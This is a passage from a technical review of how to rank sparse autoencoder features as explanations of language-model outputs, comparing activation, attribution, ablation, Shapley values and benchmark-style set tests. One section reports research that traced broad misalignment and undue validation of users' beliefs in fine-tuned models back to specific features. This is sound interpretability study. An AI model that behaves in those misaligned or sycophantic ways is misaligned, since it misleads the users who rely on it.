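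The two methods chose largely different features. On average, only 18% of the 51 or so features ranked highest by activation were also among those ranked highest by attribution. That is still likely to be better than chance, because the lists must come from a larger pool than the 103 or so features active on average, probably all the features active anywhere in the passage. Two random halves of the same 103 features would share 50%. However, if both methods had split the same features in half, the bottom halves would overlap by as much as the top halves, and the bottom lists overlapped by only 0.33%.

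Activation does badly partly because its top features hardly change with the question. Each passage comes with about five questions, so Shu and colleagues could change the question and keep nearly all the text the same. For two questions on the same passage, the top lists shared 90% of their features when ranked by activation and 50% when ranked by attribution. The answers usually differ, so a list that hardly changes can't explain much about any one answer.

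They also tried to move an answer from one question to another. They removed the top features for the original question and inserted the top features for a different question on the same passage, at the strengths recorded for that question. Both methods usually failed, though attribution again did better. The model gave the other question's answer in at most 8.0% of cases with attribution and 4.6% with activation, both when they swapped ten features.

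This experiment tests what the inserted features could do in a new context, whereas the removal experiment tests what features did. The insertion is still closer to ordinary behaviour than most steering, because the inserted strengths came from a real run. Shu and colleagues selected features separately for each input but reported accuracy over the whole dataset, so the results show which method is better on average, but not how often its ranking is right for a single answer.

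### Checking a ranking by steering

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to look for the causes of unwanted behaviour. They sampled two completions of the same prompt from a misaligned model, one with the behaviour and one without. For each feature, they estimated how much mean-ablating it would lower the log-probability of each completion, averaged over the tokens of the prompt. They took the difference between the two estimates and averaged it over many pairs of completions. This extends the Sacramento-minus-Albany score from single tokens to whole responses.

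Their formula uses the projection of the model's vector onto each feature's direction instead of the SAE encoder's activations. A feature can therefore get a score even when its encoder activation is zero.

They applied the method to two cases. In the first, training on inaccurate health information had made a model broadly misaligned, and they collected 35 pairs of completions. In the second, a model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs. For each case, they took the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. For comparison, they also took the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one.

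They then steered with each feature separately, suppressing it in the misaligned model or amplifying it in the aligned one, and GPT-5 graded the responses. In both models, the attribution list contained more features that changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

The same feature ranked first by attribution for both misalignment and undesirable validation. Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest increases from any feature on either list. GPT-5 summarised the texts that most activated the feature as long political arguments, but amplifying it made the model's responses provocative and aggressive. The texts alone would have given a reader little reason to connect the feature with either behaviour.

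This study is good evidence that attribution helps find features for steering, but it isn't a controlled comparison of two scores. The attribution list comes from comparing completions from one model, while the activation list comes from comparing two models, so the lists differ in their data as well as their formula. Averaging over pairs also favours features that matter repeatedly, so the attribution list could miss a feature that determined only one response.

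Steering is also an imperfect check because it tests what a feature could do, whereas attribution estimates what it did, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out. A list of features chosen by gradient alone might therefore have done even better in the steering test without better explaining the original responses. Suppressing a feature in the misaligned model comes closer to testing what it did, but negative steering can push the feature well past zero rather than just removing it.

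### High correlations and missed features

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* compares attribution with exact patching on its main dictionary, which has 16,384 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The attribution score is the absolute value of activation times gradient, averaged over 200 texts. Its rank correlation with exact patching was 0.838 for 1,000 randomly chosen features and above 0.95 among the 5% with the highest attribution.

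The higher figure is encouraging for ordering a list of leading candidates. It doesn't show that the list is complete, because attribution itself chose the top 5%. In the invented example from earlier sections, the saturated feature C has the largest ablation effect but a very small attribution. A feature like C would fall outside the top 5%, so it couldn't lower the correlation there.

The study also reports 98% agreement about which features pass a cut-off meant to keep the top 2%. Agreement can be that high even when the two methods' lists share only half their features. If each method selected 20 of the 1,000 features and ten on each list were missing from the other, the methods would disagree about 20 features and agree about the other 980.

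The correlation also depends strongly on the reference. A figure caption in the same paper gives correlations of 0.36 for zero ablation and 0.19 for mean ablation, and the interval around the lower one includes zero. The zero-ablation result is surprising because activation times gradient is the standard estimate of the effect of zero ablation. Both correlations are much less precise than the main result of 0.838, since the p-value of 0.01 for zero ablation would fit a sample of about 50 features. Still, 0.838 is not a general measure of how well attribution predicts ablation.

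All these scores are averages over general web text, and such averages can miss features that matter for a particular task. The paper also tested 56 features in one layer of Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues had linked to subject–verb agreement. On sentences designed for that task, 55 of the 56 ranked in the top 5% by attribution. On general web text, only 4% of them did, which is no better than choosing 5% of the dictionary at random.

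The success on the designed sentences is not fully independent evidence, because Marks and colleagues had also used gradients to find the 56 features. The failure on general text is more informative, because if averaging over unrelated text hides the features that matter for a whole task, it is even less suitable for explaining one answer.

### When an exact measurement chose worse

In one experiment, replacing a gradient estimate with an exact measurement made the results worse. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (*ScopeSAE*, 2026) trained a single SAE on vectors from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, they scored layers 3 to 11 by their importance for predicting the next token and trained on the vector from the highest-scoring layer.

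They compared three ways of choosing the layer. The gradient score is attribution applied to the layer's whole vector, with the next token's log-probability as the output score. One exact alternative removes what the layer added to the residual stream and measures the change in log-probability. The other sets the layer's whole vector to zero. They trained an SAE with each rule, put its reconstructions back into the model, and measured the change in prediction loss, where a negative number means that the model predicted better:

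| How the layer was chosen | Tokens assigned to layer 3 | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 15% | −0.197 |
| Removing the layer's addition | 18% | −0.117 |
| Setting the whole vector to zero | 100% | +0.107 |

Setting an early layer's vector to zero destroys the input to every later layer, so this rule always selected the earliest layer available. Removing only what the layer adds to the vector led to choices much closer to the gradient score's, but the resulting SAE was still worse. Zeng and colleagues argue that both ablations measure how much a deletion damages later computation, while the gradient isolates the layer's own contribution.

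The experiment doesn't fully support that argument. The gradient score is derived as an estimate of the effect of setting the whole vector to zero, and it failed as an estimate because it chose layer 3 for only 15% of tokens. It was more useful for training an SAE, but that doesn't test whether it identifies causes. The experiment also ranked layers, not features, and removing one feature is normally a far smaller change than removing a layer. The result therefore doesn't justify trusting attribution over ablation when the two disagree about a feature, though it does give a reason to check whether the ablation is a sensible intervention before treating its answer as correct.

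### The evidence taken together

Four of the studies ranked features by activation, and all four found this worse than the alternatives. They used different models, dictionaries and interventions, so the case for preferring attribution to activation is strong. There is much less evidence on whether attribution finds the right features for a single output. Only Templeton and colleagues compared the top ten features by attribution with the top ten by ablation, and they report the overlap for one prompt.

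| Study | Main result | What it explains | What the check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Attribution found 8 of the top 10 features by ablation, activation 3 | Single outputs, two prompts | What features did |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Influence predicted ablation effects best, then direct edges, then activation | Single output distributions, averaged over 20 prompts | What features did, ignoring direction |
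| Shu and colleagues | Removing the top feature broke 20% of answers with attribution, 5% with activation | Features chosen per input, accuracy averaged | What features did; the swapping test checks what they could do |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | More features on the attribution list changed behaviour | Averages over 35 and 148 pairs of responses | Mostly what features could do |
| *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* | Attribution had a correlation of 0.838 with patching, but 0.36 with zero ablation | Averages over 200 texts | What features did on average |
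| Zeng and colleagues | A gradient score chose more useful layers than two exact ablations | One layer per token, results averaged | How well an SAE trained on the chosen layers works |

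## Where removing one feature at a time misleads

Most of these comparisons treat the effect of removing one feature as the correct answer. A researcher can measure that effect perfectly and still misjudge the feature's part in the output, because the measurement shows only what happens when every other feature stays in place. Researchers can detect several of the resulting mistakes only by removing features in groups.

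### Redundant features

In the invented example, D and E have single ablation effects of 0.15 and 0.00, but removing both lowers the score by 3.00, more than a third of the total of 8.08. Adding up the single effects would wrongly suggest that the pair hardly matters.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* describes two forms of this problem. In overdetermination, several causes are each sufficient to produce the effect. If D and E both had an activation of 2, removing either would change nothing, so both would score zero. In preemption, one cause produces the effect, and another would have produced it otherwise. D and E are an example at their actual activations, because D alone sets the value of their shared term. Single ablations normally find the cause that produced the effect and miss the other. Here E's activation is so close to D's that they nearly miss both.

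The best-documented case in a language model is the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads called name movers copy the right name into the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

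Gong and colleagues tested whether standard scores could pick out the eight backups from 141 candidate heads. They measured the probability that a score ranks a random backup above a random other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Single ablation reached 0.60, attribution patching 0.65 and GradDrop 0.67. They also prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can receive the same value from any score based on a component's activation, gradient and single ablation effect in the intact model.

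Their own method measures each head's ablation effect with and without the name movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows when the name movers are removed. In the example, E's effect grows from 0 to 2.85 once D is removed. The method scored 0.94. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right components first.

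That growth shows the effect E could have, but on this input D set the value of the shared term. D's score of 0.15 is therefore the more serious mistake when explaining this output.

### Self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer, another layer compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this compensation, or self-repair, for individual attention heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with how much that logit fell when they removed the head. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

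Researchers removed attention heads from several families of models and found that, for many later heads, the remaining components compensated for the loss. The size of this self-repair varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. No fixed correction factor would therefore turn an ablation effect into the effect without self-repair.

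Some of the self-repair that follows removing a head comes from the final normalisation step rather than from backup components. Removing a head usually shortens the final residual vector, so this step divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question the idea that a dormant component wakes up. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict:

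contribution of component r = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

Here λ is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite answer. The constants ownᵣ and γᵣ are fitted for each component. Ahmad and colleagues found a roughly straight line with a reliable slope for 68 of 81 components, whereas a backup that switched on only after a failure would produce a flat line and then a jump. Of these 68, 52 had a negative slope, so they oppose the verdict more strongly when the signal is stronger. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. Removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like repair.

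The two accounts affect a ranking differently. If a backup takes over, ablation understates what the removed component did. If a counterweight was already opposing the component, the small ablation effect is a fair measure of its net contribution, and its direct effect overstates that contribution. The excess damage in GPT-2 fits both accounts, because a counterweight's opposition lowers the sum of the two single effects twice but the joint effect only once. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in the same circuit behaved as counterweights, but their main evidence comes from a single task with a one-word answer.

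Some behaviours also seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the whole circuit that four models use to represent whether something is alive, then searched for a replacement and found almost nothing. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components. These studies all removed heads, neurons, layers or connections, so it is unclear how strongly models compensate for losing one SAE feature.

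### Shapley values

One way to deal with redundancy is to share out the joint effect. Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for this in 1953, in a paper on games with many players. Start with every feature removed, restore the features one at a time in some order, and record how much the score rises at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. If v(T) is the output score when only the features in the set T are present, then

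φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i added) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T that leaves out feature i, and n is the number of features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in T come before i. For D and E, only their order relative to each other matters:

| Order | Rise when D returns | Rise when E returns |
|---|---|---|
| D before E | 3.00 | 0.00 |
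| E before D | 0.15 | 2.85 |
| Average | 1.575 | 1.425 |

The other four features don't interact, so their Shapley values equal their ablation effects. The ranking becomes C, A, D, E, B, F, and the six values add up to 8.08. Integrated gradients also gave scores that added up to 8.08, but assigned all 3.00 to D.

Removing one feature at a time can also overstate the features' total effect, and Shapley values correct this error too. Suppose a score is the product of two features, X and Y, each with an activation of 2. Removing either one lowers the score from 4 to 0, so the single effects add up to 8, twice the actual score. The Shapley values are 2 each, which add up to 4.

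The exact calculation requires the score for every subset of features, which means 65,536 subsets for 16 features and about 3 × 10³⁸ for the 128 features active at one token in the SAE of Der and colleagues. Researchers can instead average over a sample of random orders. With 100 orders, the 2,560 activations of the 20-token prompt would take about 256,000 forward passes, a hundred times as many as single ablation takes.

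There are also objections in principle to Shapley values. E gets 1.425 even though it never set the value of the shared term on this input. The average includes many states in which most features are missing, which the model would never reach on real text, so the values may describe a damaged model more than the original run. They also depend on how finely the dictionary splits features. Adding a second copy of E would lower D's Shapley value from 1.575 to 1.10, even though D and the output would be unchanged. A Shapley value of 1.575 also doesn't show whether the feature acted alone or had a near-perfect substitute.

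In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) avoided the heavy computation by explaining a much simpler function than the language model. They trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from SAE features in GPT-2 small, then explained the probes with SHAP, a set of methods for computing or approximating Shapley values. As a check, they amplified each of 116 features and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The sizes of the SHAP scores correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the sizes of the measured effects, and the signs of the scores didn't predict the direction of the effects. For the nonlinear probe, SHAP and two gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods was poor evidence that any of them was right. The study isn't evidence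 against using Shapley values to explain the model's own output, since a probe can rely on features that the model doesn't use.

How much removing one feature at a time misleads depends on how strongly the features interact. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features at one token of a prompt and removed 384 random subsets of them. They fitted an additive formula, with one coefficient per feature, to 256 of the results and used it to predict the other 128. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the subsets averaged 0.978. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the average to 0.996. Interactions mattered more when they steered a model with combinations of 16 features, where the pair terms raised the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

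The result for ordinary features is encouraging, but those features were chosen by activation, which often misses the influential ones. Single ablation can also be badly wrong about one pair even when an additive formula fits well overall. In the invented example, the best additive formula explains 93% of the variance over all subsets, yet single ablation gives D less than a tenth of its Shapley value. The formula's coefficients for D and E, 1.575 and 1.425, equal their Shapley values, although the two methods can differ when three or more features interact. For a shortlist of about 16 features, fitting the formula to a few hundred forward passes is therefore a practical substitute for the full calculation.

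### Features that cancel one another

Redundancy makes important features look unimportant, and cancellation can make an arbitrary feature look like one of the most important in the dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan) traces the problem to a few extremely large values that early layers write into x, mostly at particular tokens. Later attention layers attend to these tokens by default. In the middle layers of the affected models, nearly all the variance of x lies along a single direction, the first principal component.

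An SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction with one feature that points along it or with several that point partly along it. Suppose the model's vector has length 10 along this direction. Two features that lean 60 degrees away from it, on opposite sides, can reproduce the vector if each has an activation of 10. Each feature contributes 5 along the dominant direction and 8.7 at right angles to it, and the two sideways components cancel. Removing one feature leaves a sideways component of 8.7 that the model's vector did not contain. Removing both eliminates the dominant component but leaves no sideways component.

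The training objective of many SAEs doesn't favour a single feature over multiple features. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k features with the highest encoder scores at each token and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalise large activations, so both solutions are equally good as long as they fit within k features. Which solution the SAE learns, and which directions its features point in, depends on the random initialisation.

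Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, using several random seeds for each model. They ranked the features by how much zeroing each one worsened the model's predictions, averaged over text. They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The top 50 features are the most likely to head a list of explanations, but in five strongly affected models only 5 to 11% of them recurred, compared with 47 to 63% of the whole dictionary.

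They then split each top feature's contribution into the part along the dominant direction and the part at right angles to it. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the increases in prediction loss were:

| What they removed from the top 50 features | One feature at a time, effects added up | All 50 together |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contribution | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Only the part along the dominant direction | 0.28 | 4.43 |
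| Only the part at right angles | 5.07 | 1.98 |

Removing the features one at a time did damage almost entirely by upsetting the cancellation, while removing them together did damage mostly by taking away the dominant direction, which the model needs. The single ablations were measured correctly but were misleading about each feature's function.

Delisle and Tan also ranked features by activation times gradient and by integrated gradients. With either score, no more than 17% of the top 50 features recurred across the same five models. Agreement between ablation and attribution on the leading features therefore doesn't show that another training run would produce the same ones.

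The paper's main remedy is to subtract the dominant component from x before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, the remedy is to drop from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. This excludes at most 4% of the features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recur. The excluded features still matter as a group, as the joint removal in Qwen shows, so it seems sensible to remove them together and report the result as a single entry in the ranking.

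The problem doesn't affect every model or SAE. In two Gemma 2 models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred without any correction. With SAEs that penalise activation strength, like those of Templeton and colleagues, 95 to 100% recurred in every model tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

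Recurrence across training runs is also a weak test, since two features can point in the same direction but be active on different tokens. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched features between training runs on image models and removed each feature and its match separately. The two removals had nearly the same effect on the output for 12% to 70% of pairs across three settings.

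### Changes in which later features are active

To understand why a feature mattered, a researcher may remove it and see which features change in the next layer. TopK SAEs can exaggerate these changes because they keep only the k highest encoder scores and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features in the next layer have scores of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. If the removal lowers the second score by only 0.15, to 2.95, the second feature's activation drops from 3.1 to zero and the third's jumps from zero to 3.0.

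Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, removed single features in five pairs of public TopK SAEs for consecutive layers of three small Pythia models. The set of active features in the next layer changed in 74 to 89% of cases. When it changed, the features that entered or left the set accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared change in activations. In a pair of SAEs without the TopK rule, features switched on or off in 69% of cases, but they accounted for only 5% of the change because their activations were close to zero when they switched.

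A gradient-based graph holds the set of active features fixed, so it misses the jumps that occur when that set changes. In one pair of SAEs, its median error in predicting the new activations was 74% of the size of the true change. Li reduced the error to 12% by using the gradients to predict every encoder score, then applying the TopK rule again to choose the active features.

Better predictions of the activations didn't give better predictions of the output. On a test of subject–verb agreement, Li inserted the predicted activations into the model and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true one. The average error was 0.285 with the new method, 0.146 with the ordinary graph, and 0.237 for a prediction of no change. The vectors of the entering and leaving features add up to a bigger change than the one in the model, and a change in the SAE's error term cancels the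 excess.

If the later SAE only reads the model's activity, its TopK cut-off doesn't change the ablation's effect on the output, but it can mislead someone interpreting that effect. A feature that appears in the next layer after an ablation may look like a backup taking over when it has only crossed the cut-off. Removing that feature as well and measuring the output score would show whether it affects the output.

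### Removing and restoring sets of features

Tests on sets of features can detect effects that single ablations miss. For a removal curve, a researcher removes the top feature in a ranking, then the top two together, then the top three, and records the output score each time. A restoration curve starts with all features removed and puts them back in the same order. Each point takes one forward pass, so testing the top 20 features both ways takes about 40 passes.

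The curves for two rankings of the example's features are:

| Ranking and test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By ablation effect (C, A, B, D, E, F), removed | 8.08 | 4.10 | 2.10 | 1.50 | 1.35 | −1.50 | 0.00 |
| By Shapley value (C, A, D, E, B, F), removed | 8.08 | 4.10 | 2.10 | 1.95 | −0.90 | −1.50 | 0.00 |
| By ablation effect, restored | 0.00 | 3.98 | 5.98 | 6.58 | 9.58 | 9.58 | 8.08 |
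| By Shapley value, restored | 0.00 | 3.98 | 5.98 | 8.98 | 8.98 | 9.58 | 8.08 |

Removing a set of features tests whether the output depends on them, while restoring the set tests whether it is enough to produce the output. The two tests give different top three features. Removing C, A and B lowers the score more than removing C, A and D, because E makes up for the loss of D. But restoring C, A and D recovers far more of the score than restoring C, A and B.

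*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares this general pattern to logic gates. D and E act like the inputs of an OR gate, where either is enough, while X and Y in the product example act like the inputs of an AND gate, where both are necessary. The paper proves that single changes to a normal run can miss the inputs of an OR gate, and that single restorations to a disrupted run can miss those of an AND gate. The smallest set that preserves the behaviour therefore needs only one input from each OR gate but every input from each AND gate. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour needs every input from each OR gate but only one from each AND gate. A short list of features can pass a restoration test even though it leaves out E.

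### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use restoration curves to compare methods for finding circuits. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark covers indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. For each method, they keep a growing share of the model's components, from 0.1% to 100%, and replace the others with their activations on a contrasting prompt. At each size k they calculate the faithfulness,

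f(k) = (S with the top k kept − S with none kept) / (S of the full model − S with none kept)

where S is a logit difference. A value of 1 means that the kept components match the full model. Two measures summarise the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f and rewards components that raise the score. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, so it penalises a circuit that outperforms the model as well as one that falls short. Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining everything the model does, including the parts that work against the answer.

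Applied to the example, with equal steps and zero ablation, the measures favour different rankings:

| Ranking | Order | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect, signed | C, A, B, D, E, F | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Ablation effect, absolute size | C, A, F, B, D, E | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value, signed | C, A, D, E, B, F | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Shapley value, absolute size | C, A, D, F, E, B | 0.78 | 0.25 |

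Edin and colleagues object that CMD gives methods a worse score for correctly finding components that oppose the answer, because including those components lowers f. This happens in the second row, where F comes third and CMD gets worse. In the bottom row, F comes fourth and CMD improves, because D is already included and f would be too high without F. The objection holds for some rankings, but CMD can also improve when a method finds a suppressor, if the features that the suppressor acts on are ranked before it.

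The benchmark has separated methods clearly in some cases. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that on the indirect object task in a small Qwen model, random scores had a CMD of 0.72, plain attribution 0.15, and two forms of integrated gradients 0.01 and 0.02. On easy science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, however, plain attribution scored 0.11 and one of those forms of integrated gradients 0.30. One team achieved the best CPR on some tasks by averaging several methods' scores, and another improved CMD by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data.

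These results are about heads, MLP layers and the connections between them, which Arora and colleagues note are coarser than individual features. Each circuit also applies to a whole task, so a good result doesn't show that the method ranks components correctly on any one prompt. A researcher could plot the same curves for the features active on a single prompt, but the benchmark doesn't include that test.

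### What set tests leave open about order

A set test can show that D and E matter together, that a shortlist is enough to produce the answer, or that the shortlist is missing something important. It reveals much less about the order of the features within the list, because each point on a curve depends only on which features are in the set. For example, applying the benchmark's sizes to 2,560 activations would make the smallest sets 2, 5, 12 and 25 features, so swapping the sixth feature with the twelfth would leave every result the same.

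Testing sets of every size doesn't solve this, because the height of each step depends on which features were removed before it. The steps are 0.15 and 2.85 if the researcher removes D before E, but 0.00 and 3.00 if E goes first. Averaging over both orders gives the Shapley values again, with the same drawbacks. A set can also pass the test while containing features that do nothing, and only further removals would reveal them.

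It is sensible to also remove the top ten features together and compare the effect with the sum of their ten single effects, which takes one extra forward pass. A large gap shows that the features interact and that their ranking depends on how credit is divided among them, but a small gap is weaker evidence that the ranking is sound. For example, the sum and the joint effect for the top 50 features in Qwen-2.5-7B were 5.50 and 5.65, even though the single and joint removals caused damage in different ways.

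## Relevance judgments: deciding which features count as explanatory

To test whether features are ranked in the right order, evaluators must decide whether each feature helps explain this output, and perhaps how much. Search engine researchers had to make the same kind of decision about documents before they could compare engines.

### The Cranfield experiments and TREC

*Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) traces the method to tests of library catalogues in the 1950s. In an early comparison of two cataloguing systems, rival groups searched 15,000 entries for material on 98 requests. Each group decided for itself what was relevant, and their judgments were quite different. Cyril Cleverdon, who ran the later tests at Cranfield in England, concluded that everyone should use one central set of judgments.

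Cleverdon's first large test, Cranfield I, compared four ways of indexing 18,000 papers. Each of its 1,200 questions targeted one paper, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. Cranfield II was smaller but closer to real searching. Cleverdon asked the scientists behind about 200 recent papers to write down the question their paper addressed and to rate each of its references for relevance on a scale of 1 to 5. Students then checked all 1,400 documents against all the questions, and the scientists judged anything the students found. Researchers could test any new search method on the resulting 221 questions and their complete set of graded judgments.

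Such a fixed set of queries, documents and judgments is called a test collection. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started in 1992, built much larger ones. For its main early task, TREC staff wrote 50 topics a year, each with a short title, a one-sentence description and a narrative explaining what would count as relevant. Research groups ran their engines on the same documents and sent in ranked lists. The person who wrote a topic usually judged whether each document was relevant, answering yes or no. A document counted as relevant if any part of it was, however small. Judging one year's documents took about 75 person-days, even though the assessors read only a small part of the collection.

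### What carries over to features

The parts of a test collection correspond to parts of the feature problem:

| Search engine test | Test of feature rankings |
|---|---|
| Topic, with its narrative | Input, output and output score |
| Documents | Features active on that input |
| Relevance judgment | Decision on whether a feature contributed |
| Assessor | Usually an intervention |
| Search engine | Scoring method, such as activation or gradient attribution |

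The output score serves the same purpose as a query's narrative, which describes what counts as relevant. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had new assessors judge a 2019 TREC collection whose queries have no narratives. One query was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder). One assessor imagined a reader who had a sibling with cerebral palsy and wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms, and rejected nearly every passage that didn't name specific types. Their agreement was barely above chance. Two researchers judging features for "why Sacramento?" could diverge in the same way if only one of them had Albany in mind as the alternative.

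The correspondence fails in several places. One is that a feature can work against the answer, as F does in the invented example, whereas a document can't be worse than irrelevant. Judging features by the absolute size of their effect keeps F in the collection. It is best to record the sign too, so that someone who wants only the features that supported the answer can use the same judgments.

Relevance also depends on which other features are present. According to Voorhees's *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, the Cranfield method assumes that each document's relevance is independent of the others. This is a simplification even for documents, since a second copy of an article adds nothing, but an assessor can still judge each article by reading it alone. Feature E can't be judged this way because its effect is 0 if D is present and 2.85 if D is absent.

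Another difference is that the relevance judgments come from an experiment rather than a reader. Reading a document doesn't change it, whereas an ablation alters the model and measures the altered version. Some scoring methods, such as gradient attribution, also approximate the ablation's effect, and a ranking by ablation effect would score perfectly if the same ablations supplied the judgments. The test therefore measures how well a method predicts the effect of that particular ablation, so its scores are only as good a guide to explanation as the ablation itself.

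Relevance judgments for one dictionary don't apply to another, because the features are different. Voorhees warns that scores from different test collections are not comparable, and that even a subset of a collection counts as a different collection. So if a scoring method does better on one SAE than another method does on a different SAE, that doesn't show that it is the better method.

### Judgments from measured effects

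The simplest way to judge relevance from interventions is to set a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 1 on the absolute ablation effect makes A, C and F relevant. Applying the same threshold to the features' Shapley values adds D and E.

D belongs on the list, but the case for E is much weaker because E was only a substitute. A method would lose credit for ranking D highly if the judgments came from single ablations, and gain credit for ranking E highly if they came from Shapley values. A reasonable compromise is to treat the pair as one item and give credit once, for whichever member the method ranks first. This only works if someone has already found the pair by removing features together.

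The threshold is arbitrary. Lowering it to 0.5 would add B, and raising it to 1.75 would drop F. It also doesn't transfer between prompts. An effect of 1 is an eighth of the total score here but would exceed the total on a prompt with a logit difference of 0.8. Expressing the threshold as a share of the output score helps, unless that score is close to zero. Another rule, suggested by Cho and colleagues' comparison with random features of similar activation, is to call a feature relevant if its effect is larger than those of nearly all the random features. This filters out noise, but a very small effect would pass if the measurement were sensitive enough.

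Grading each feature's relevance loses less information than marking it relevant or not. For example, effects of at least 3 could get a grade of 3, effects from 1 to 3 a grade of 2, and effects from 0.5 to 1 a grade of 1. C would then get 3, A and F would get 2, B would get 1, and D and E would get 0.

Human assessors find grades hard to apply consistently. Parry and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the original and new assessors was 0.28 to 0.31 for yes-or-no judgments, but only 0.11 to 0.19 with four grades. This is not a reason to avoid grading features, because zero ablation gives essentially the same number each time a researcher repeats it with the same settings. Grading that number adds no inconsistency, and the researcher can keep the measured effect and choose the grades later.

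### Models with a known mechanism

If a model was built to a known design, the design can supply the relevance judgments. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream. Attention heads carry out the steps that combine tokens, and MLP layers carry out the rest. Anyone can read from the program which directions feed into the output.

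Even these judgments require a convention, because the correct circuit in Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer depended on the type of ablation. The program also shows which variables can affect the output, but some of them may make no difference on a given input.

Compiled models are unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and by default their variables don't share directions, so they lack the superposition that SAEs are meant to untangle. InterpBench, a collection that Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, is more realistic because it trains small transformers to follow a known design. The training works roughly as follows:

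1. assign each variable in the design to a component of the network;
2. run the design and the network on two inputs, and copy one variable's value, and the matching component's activation, from one run into the other;
3. adjust the network's weights so that its output changes as the design's output does;
4. make the same kind of swap in components with no assigned role, and adjust the weights so that the output stays the same.

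Gradient descent sets the weights, so they look more like an ordinary model's. The collection also includes a version of the indirect object task. But step 4 trains away complications that make real models difficult, such as backup heads outside the main circuit. The known labels also apply to whole components, so someone who trains an SAE on such a model still has to work out which SAE features correspond to which variables.

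Models with known mechanisms are most useful for finding errors in scoring methods. A method that fails on one probably has a flaw or a bug, while success is weak evidence that it would work on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Judging features by their descriptions

People or language models can also read a description of each feature and judge whether the feature seems to explain the output. This requires no further access to the model, but it measures only how plausible the explanation seems. A reader going by descriptions would probably have rejected the political-arguments feature that Dupre la Tour and Mossing found.

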